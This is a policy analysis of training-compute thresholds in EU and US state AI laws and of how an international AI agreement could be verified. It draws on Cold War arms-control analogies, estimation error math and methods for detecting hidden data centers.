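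The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules since August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July. It delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems and gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments left the 10^25 threshold in place, although the technology lobby group CCIA had called it "outdated" (Euronews, 2025).

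California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

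Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above the threshold. The report must cover topics such as intended uses and supported languages, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. It does not have to include a compute figure. Nor does the existence of a report show that a model is above the threshold, because developers may put the required information in an ordinary system card, which they also publish for smaller models.

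The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the same report. A large developer must also file its addresses, main owners and contacts with a state office before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the state's financial regulator can consider further reporting requirements. These could presumably include FLOP figures.

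Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report. From January 2028, its law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from their bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. But even in Illinois, a company that claims all its models are below the threshold would have no reason to hire an auditor.

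| Law | Threshold | Margin of error | Who receives the FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 30% | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None stated | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | None stated | Nobody, unless the regulator asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | None in the definition | Possibly auditors, from 2028 |

### What counts toward the threshold

The Commission asks developers to count all the computation that adds to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data they later discard. The count excludes safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of any larger model used for distillation. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

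California and New York count compute from the first training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes by the developer. Illinois also counts the original run and material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The California and New York definitions don't mention synthetic data.

The rules for counting compute can matter more than any measurement error. In the earlier example, a small model with 100 billion active parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens, half of them written by a model ten times as large. Under the EU rules, the small model's compute total depends on what the developer did with the synthetic text.

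| Synthetic text | EU total, FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Kept private | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept private, after discarding nine-tenths of what the large model wrote | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |

An outsider who multiplied parameters by tokens would get 6 × 10^24 every time. It is also unclear whether the model in the last row exceeds the American threshold, because that depends on whether generating training data counts as training.

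The rules for modified models create a similar problem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The original developer may never have published its training compute.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in a developer's own figure, because even developers may not know exactly how much compute they use, especially before training. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and still be within the accepted error.

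An outsider's estimate can be off by more than this margin even with excellent data. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer disclosed that training its model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the low end of the usual range, the result would be about 4 × 10^23, or 40 percent lower.

### The chance of being on the wrong side

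Suppose that outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^26. The model is above the threshold only if the true figure is more than 2.5 times the estimate. Assume that the error is log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Then

z = 1.645 × ln(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ ln(error factor)

where the error factor gives the 90 percent interval. The chance that the model is above the threshold is the share of a standard bell curve that lies beyond z. With an error factor of 3, z is 1.37 and the chance is about 9 percent.

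The table repeats the calculation for the error factors behind Epoch AI's three confidence labels. It includes Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26).

| Estimate, FLOP | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 9% | 26% | 33% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| 2.5 × 10^26 | 91% | 74% | 67% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

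As estimates become less accurate, the probability that a model exceeds the threshold moves toward 50 percent. If a regulator exempted every model with an estimate of 4 × 10^25, it would wrongly exempt 9 in 100 of them with the best estimates and 33 in 100 with the worst. It would wrongly regulate the same proportions if it covered every model with an estimate of 2.5 × 10^26.

To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5 percent, a regulator needs an estimate that exceeds the threshold by the full error factor. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, error factors of 3, 10 and 31 require estimates of at least 3 × 10^26, 10^27 and 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest factor applies to speculative evidence, and the estimate it requires is six times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. A regulator with only speculative evidence therefore could not confidently place any known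 model above the threshold.

A regulator that screens many models also has to consider how many fall on each side of the threshold. Suppose 100 models actually used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 20 used 2.5 × 10^26, and the regulator flags every model whose estimate is above 10^26.

| Error factor | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| 31 | 33 | 13 | 7 |

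With an error factor of 10, the estimates put about three-quarters of the models on the correct side of the threshold, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged models are exempt because models below the threshold outnumber those above it five to one. The regulator could instead flag only models with estimates above 2.5 × 10^26. That would reduce false alarms from 26 to about 10 but double the missed models from 5 to 10. Governments faced the same choice between false alarms and missed violations when they used uncertain estimates to check compliance with the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

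Outside estimates have already put a model on the wrong side, as Epoch AI's benchmark method did with Qwen-2.5 72B and the EU threshold.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* erred in the other direction by underestimating the compute used to train current models. It states that none of them meets California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above the current generation. But Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was already above the threshold, and that even GPT-4 was within a factor of five of it.

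### What outside estimates can settle

Outside estimates are good enough for deciding which developers to question. If an estimate is wrong, the developer loses some time answering, which is much less serious than a wrongful fine. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model, and the AI Office can request documents on the computing resources and energy that went into it. If the documents show that its developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can fine the developer.

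Estimates can also help test some companies' denials that they crossed a compute threshold. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. A company with 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years, so a regulator could believe its denial unless the company had rented more chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of an estimated 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and could have done the same work in under two days. Counting chips therefore helps to clear small companies but is almost no help in checking a frontier lab's denial.

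If a developer denies that an open-weight model crossed a compute threshold, outsiders can usually test the denial directly by estimating training compute from the model's parameter and token counts, unless the model is close to the threshold or the developer used a lot of private synthetic data.

Nobody outside the company can determine whether a closed model near the threshold has crossed it. A regulator would need records of how long each training job ran and on how many chips, including records of reinforcement learning and discarded synthetic text. It would also need records to find models that a company uses internally and never releases. The California and New York laws cover a developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, and outsiders can't observe that intention.

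Employees can also reveal things that satellites miss, as the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik did. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to California's attorney general.

By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the state's definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, one criterion is "external verifiability", meaning whether anyone other than the developer can determine that a model is covered. The current definition does poorly on this criterion for closed models. Requiring developers to publish the FLOP figure in their transparency reports would help, though outsiders would still have to trust the figure.

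### How many models the thresholds will cover

Regulators also need to know how many models to prepare for. Estimates are better suited to this count than to judging a single model, because some of the errors cancel out across models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in historical proportions. Epoch AI (2025), in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, instead started from the number of notable models released each year and the size of the largest training run, which it expected to grow 4.6-fold a year.

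| Forecast | For | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | No figure | 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | No figure | 235 (61–528) |

The ranges aren't directly comparable, because Kumar and Manning's are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a cautious scenario to an aggressive one. The two forecasts also aren't independent, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. In May 2025 it had 156 notable models above 10^23 FLOP, when researchers knew of at least 324 models in total. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once in its forecast.

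These omissions push the counts down, but other evidence suggests the counts could be too high. In 2024, final training runs took only about 7 percent of OpenAI's cloud bill, far less than the share Kumar and Manning assumed. Anthropic also stated that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, which makes the lower end of Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027 more plausible. Outsiders will have trouble checking, since most closed models from 2026 have no compute estimate.

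As more models cross the threshold, regulators' work will grow more in the EU than in the United States. The EU requires a notice and a risk assessment for each model. The heaviest American duties depend on a developer's revenue, so if a dozen companies made 200 models above the threshold, American regulators would still have only a dozen companies to supervise.

### Whether training compute is still a good measure

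As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change, although reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

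Better training methods cause the opposite problem, since a capable model may need too little compute to be covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments to a state advisory group, warns that algorithmic efficiency and distillation could make thresholds obsolete. Suppose a model once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and new reasoning methods give the same performance with a tenth of the compute. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it is exempt from all three state laws. Raising the threshold would remove outdated models from coverage but exempt more of these efficient ones.

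The laws also don't count the compute customers use to run a finished model. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities if one, like o3, reasons at length before answering.

The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. It defends the measure because developers can estimate compute fairly easily, and can do so before training begins, when no test of abilities is possible. The EU threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold.

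This is a good defense of the threshold as a first filter, but it supports the EU's law better than the state laws, which have no similar way to cover a particular model below the threshold. California's lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers are covered and replaced it with annual recommendations from the technology department. The EU's way of covering those models is easier to use from outside than the threshold, because anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do without knowing how much compute went into it.

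### Alternatives to a fixed number

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan for.

This threshold is hard to apply because someone has to know the size of the largest run. If the largest is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and GPT-4.5 is probably covered. If the record had grown fivefold again in the following year, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 would probably be exempt.

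Outsiders would then have to estimate two numbers. If each has an error factor of 3 and the errors are independent, their ratio has an error factor of 4.7. For a model that appears to be 2.5 times below the line, the chance that it is actually above it rises from 9 to 17 percent. Errors that affect both estimates equally, such as a wrong assumption about number format, would cancel. A developer would also find it hard to know before training whether it was covered, because the answer depends on figures its rivals keep secret. A regulator that received every company's figures could remove that uncertainty by announcing the threshold each year.

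Lawmakers have also tried tests based on cost. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, covered models above 10^26 operations only if the training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*. The RAISE Act originally had a $100 million test too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

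Such a test adds a conversion factor, much as the CIA's ruble estimates did. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024, that costs $135 million. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would cut the cost of the same number of operations to about $68 million, and the model would be exempt.

Company revenue is easier to check than compute or training cost, especially when the accounts are audited. But it is a poor guide to what a company is building. A new lab with rich investors and few customers could train a very large model and still avoid the heaviest duties in all three states.

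A test based on a company's total compute spending would avoid some of these problems. Outsiders estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute bill to within 8 percent, partly from leaks, while estimates for individual closed models may be off by a factor of 10 or more. Because the law would apply to companies instead of models, nobody would need to decide which synthetic data counted toward which model. But the test would also cover companies that spend heavily on compute to serve customers or recommend videos and train no frontier models, so it would need an exemption for them.

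A more direct solution would be a law that puts evaluators inside frontier labs. Evaluators who could see training records would not need to guess utilization, number format or the amount of discarded data. They could also test models before release and notice any that were unusually capable for their compute. But the law would still have to define which companies must admit evaluators, and regulators would need outside estimates to find companies that wrongly claimed to be exempt.

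## What outside monitoring can verify in an international agreement

A regulator can order a company to hand over its training records, but a government has no such power over a rival state. It has to rely on national technical means, such as its own satellites, and on whatever access the other side grants. American and Soviet negotiators worked within these constraints by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could count, and the size of underground nuclear tests, which distant seismometers could measure only roughly.

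### Launchers instead of missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced one agreement on offensive weapons in 1972 and another in 1979, which never formally took effect. The missile limits in both agreements applied to launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, and neither limited military spending. Launchers were the better choice because analysts could count them far more accurately than missiles in storage, as the later figures for the SS-20 confirmed.

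The 1972 agreement also protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Either side could therefore complain about a suspicious cover without knowing what was under it. The Soviet Union did so when American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos during construction work, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

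Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo, so the 1979 treaty used counting rules. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. At two bases in Ukraine, where silos for two types of missile looked alike, the Soviet Union agreed to count every silo as holding the type with several warheads, although some did not. These rules were designed to overcount, but analysts could apply them using flight tests and photographs.

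The 1972 agreement limited what was easy to count, but it put no limit on warheads, and both countries went on fitting more of them to each missile.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Underground tests were harder to monitor than silos. Seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections mattered. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

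In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two countries agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Seismometers thousands of kilometers away record the waves from an explosion. Seismologists express the size of the waves as a magnitude, which rises by one when the waves are ten times as large. They relate it to the explosion's energy, or yield, with

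magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the rock. American seismologists had worked out their values mostly from tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude there.

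Published values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) ≈ 6.08

An analyst who used the Nevada constants would calculate a yield of

10^((6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81) ≈ 460 kilotons

and conclude that the Soviets had exceeded the limit threefold. American analysts knew about the difference in the rock and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they disagreed about its size. By these constants it should be about 0.4. With a correction of only 0.2, the legal test would still appear to be about 260 kilotons.

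In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though he admitted the evidence was ambiguous. Many American seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

To settle the argument, analysts needed an explosion at the site whose yield they knew from other evidence. More recordings from the same stations could not have settled it, because the error was the same for every test there. The 1974 treaty required each side to give the other the yields of past tests for calibration, but only after ratification, which did not happen until 1990.

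The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in 1988, with one explosion in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each side measured the other's explosion on site. The American team put a cable in a hole near the explosive and timed the shock wave as it crushed the cable. The speed of the shock gives the yield and doesn't depend on the rock hundreds of kilometers away. The governments had agreed that both yields would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. If estimated from seismic readings with the Nevada constants, a Soviet test in that range would look like 320 to 460 kilotons.

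The experiment gave seismologists a reference point and showed both governments that they could admit foreign technicians to a test site. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### Which limits on AI outsiders could check

An AI agreement could limit hardware, as SALT did, or the amount of computation in a training run, as the test ban treaty limited yield. These are the main options:

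| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | The chips inside |
| Chips owned | Production, sales and trade records | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Computing rate of one cluster | A rough ceiling, from its power supply | Type of chip and how the chips are connected |
| FLOP per training run | Almost nothing | Duration, utilization, number format and share of the cluster |

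Limits on data centers and chips are most like the launcher limits. A limit on FLOP is more like the 150-kiloton limit but harder to check, because a nuclear test sends a signal around the world at a known moment, while a training run may look from outside like any other work on the same chips.

Even so, all four complete agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in their literature review in *How to Catch a GPU* include a FLOP limit. Three also limit hardware. One of these is a draft treaty led by the United States and China, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop AI from becoming much more capable than people. Groups led by Ananthi Al Ramiah and Andrea Miotti wrote two of the others, and Anthony Aguirre wrote the fourth.

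| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah's group | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti's group | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s |

The compute limit in the strictest ban is a thousand times lower than in the loosest. Several existing models already exceed the strictest limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

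A hardware limit can partly replace a FLOP limit. A cluster with a peak rate of 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Inspectors who could confirm the cluster's size would hardly need to know what it was computing. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take less than ten months, so that limit would give much less protection.

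The test ban also suggests how to improve estimates of FLOP. If inspectors watched one declared training run from start to finish, they could compare its true FLOP with its chip-hours and electricity use, then apply the result to the developer's other runs. This would correct an error shared by all the estimates, such as a wrong assumption about utilization. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same for decades, but developers change their chips, number formats and training methods about every year, and inspectors would have to repeat the calibration each time.

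An agreement that limited chips would have the same problem SALT had with warheads, because developers could still get more out of each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. For this reason, some proposals would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, but research is even less visible to satellites than training is.

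### Finding undeclared data centers

A limit on hardware works only if the monitors know about all the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into preventing violations on known chips, tracking new chips and finding undeclared existing chips. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips is the first of these to become impractical.

Satellite images work well for finding AI data centers down to about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that large usually has cooling towers or a big chiller plant, which is unusual for a building with so little floor space. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At a tenth of a megawatt, the equipment fits in a shipping container and doesn't look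 distinctive from outside.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one small open study, in which an automated classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. If a classifier screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check.

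Heat and electricity use don't single out AI sites, because many other buildings use as much power. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with a 70 percent interval, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They thought this was probably an undercount because company-owned and Chinese sites were missing. Most data centers at the time did little or no AI work. Monitors would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and other sites that use a lot of power day and night. If they lowered the cutoff to 0.1 megawatts, they would have 10,000 to 30,000 data centers to check, according to Pilz and Heim.

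With access to a country's electricity meters, monitors could find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s use about as much electricity as 20 American households, and that they use it around the clock, unlike most businesses, which close at night. Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. British Columbia's power company compared the electricity entering local lines with what customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by illegal cannabis growers by more than 80 percent.

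Meter data would not identify every site, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would be needed. If a fraction f of the candidate buildings belong to a secret project, the chance that n inspections find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one building in 1,800 contains a hidden computing site, inspectors need about 5,400 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Parshall estimates that catching a project of 10^26 FLOP spread over many small American sites would take roughly 3,000 to 7,000 inspections a year for two years. By comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A project of 10^25 FLOP would need fewer sites, so it would be harder to catch and could take as many as 40,000 inspections.

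These figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors recognize the chips whenever they enter the right building, that the meter data have not been falsified, and that all the power comes from the grid. These assumptions are reasonable for a government checking on private companies but much less reasonable for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat might control the utility that supplied the data.

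### Tracing chips and listening to people

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the agreement would regulate those chips, which many data centers don't have. Trade records are already informative. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data, counted as H100 equivalents. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

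A million H100s are a small share of the total, but at 40 percent utilization they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month, enough to reach the highest limit in any of the four proposals. The remainder is also no larger than the accounting error Epoch AI corrected in its ownership data in April. Monitors who subtracted known chips from total sales could therefore miss a large secret stock, or suspect one that didn't exist.

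Tracking would work better for chips made after an agreement began. Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared site. They would still have to find the older chips, but those would matter less as they aged.

Informants can reveal what records and sensors miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work as three of its six "layers" of verification. These need no new technology, but nobody can say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The size of the Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret until Pasechnik defected, even though the program had a huge staff.

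### Training across many sites

Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centers because the chips must constantly exchange results. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places work separately for a while and combine their results less often. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that splits 100,000 H100s across 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept a distributed run even if it cost 30 percent more.

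An agreement that covered only very large data centers could miss a very large training run spread across smaller clusters, so Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored clusters as low as 16 H100s. One such cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins, but many working together could reach it quickly.

More sites also mean more chances of being caught. If monitors had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 20 percent, that would rise to 99 percent. Every site also needs people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might reveal it.

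Hardware improvements make monitoring harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an increase of about 1.6-fold a year in the computing a chip does per watt. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this would cut the power needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that required 100 megawatts would need only 10 after about a year and a half, which would make it harder to detect in a way that missile silos did not become.

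Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that monitors could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, even without distributed training, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### What inspectors and chip records would add

Inspectors inside a declared data center could count the chips, install cameras and check that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. Chips could eventually report their own location, for instance by answering signals from several servers at known locations, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But a chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

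Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. One method, called compute accounting, starts with the operator's log of every job. Inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, then calculate whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a banned run. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of the site's hours to rule it out. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent.

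A power meter could help check the log. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter designed to detect this pattern. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Disguised runs were harder to detect but required more compute. The result is promising, since Scher and Thiergart had expected this kind of test to be difficult, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

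To measure FLOP, inspectors would need records from the chips or the network between them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check such records without handing over a company's secrets:

1. While the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code from the data, program and model in use. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would produce a different code.
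2. The operator sends the real files to a neutral data center that both governments have inspected and secured.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Each government receives only the answer.

The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip or a separate device on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build separate devices within several months, whereas a new chip feature would take years to spread. Governments could also inspect a simple device more thoroughly than an advanced chip, because nobody can check the chip's full structure without destroying it.

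### The cost in secrecy

Letting others count its missile silos reveals little else about a country, but letting them inspect a data center could reveal more, because the chips may also do commercial or intelligence work. Daley points out that an inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading lab works.

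Even limited reports could reveal more than intended. A series of them might show how often a lab runs experiments, and better analysis might later extract more from stored data. Daley fears a cycle in which each side restricts access to protect its secrets, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Inspection methods like the neutral data center would help, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state.

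No method removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven, and neither number was based on seismology alone. For AI, Daley asks how large an undeclared training run monitors would have to detect, with what probability and how soon. Speed matters more than it did for nuclear tests, because a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and its owner could then copy the model. An inspection after three months might prove the violation, but it would be too late to prevent it.

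### Whether verification is feasible soon

Researchers seem to disagree sharply about how soon governments could verify such an agreement. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they see no political will for it. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could evade the chip and network methods until researchers make substantial progress.

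Much of the difference comes from how much access each group assumes. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips, and all but the smallest clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and that verification must protect those secrets. Governments could start sooner if they accepted intrusive inspections, as Scher and Thiergart also argue. Without them, governments would have to wait for technology that is mostly unbuilt.

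The reports are also less independent than they look, because Aaron Scher helped write three of them and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. The claim that a treaty would work today therefore deserves more scrutiny than the list of unsolved problems, though the technical analysis may still be right. That claim also depends on finding nearly all the existing chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest part of any such plan.

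With today's tools and no inspections, outsiders could probably check a limit on building very large data centers, and could estimate a country's total chips with a substantial margin of error. They could not check a FLOP limit at a frontier lab. Daley proposes that governments, labs and chip makers test monitoring methods together before negotiating. Seismologists from many countries did this for two decades, and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used their work. Daley warns that AI would require much shorter cycles.
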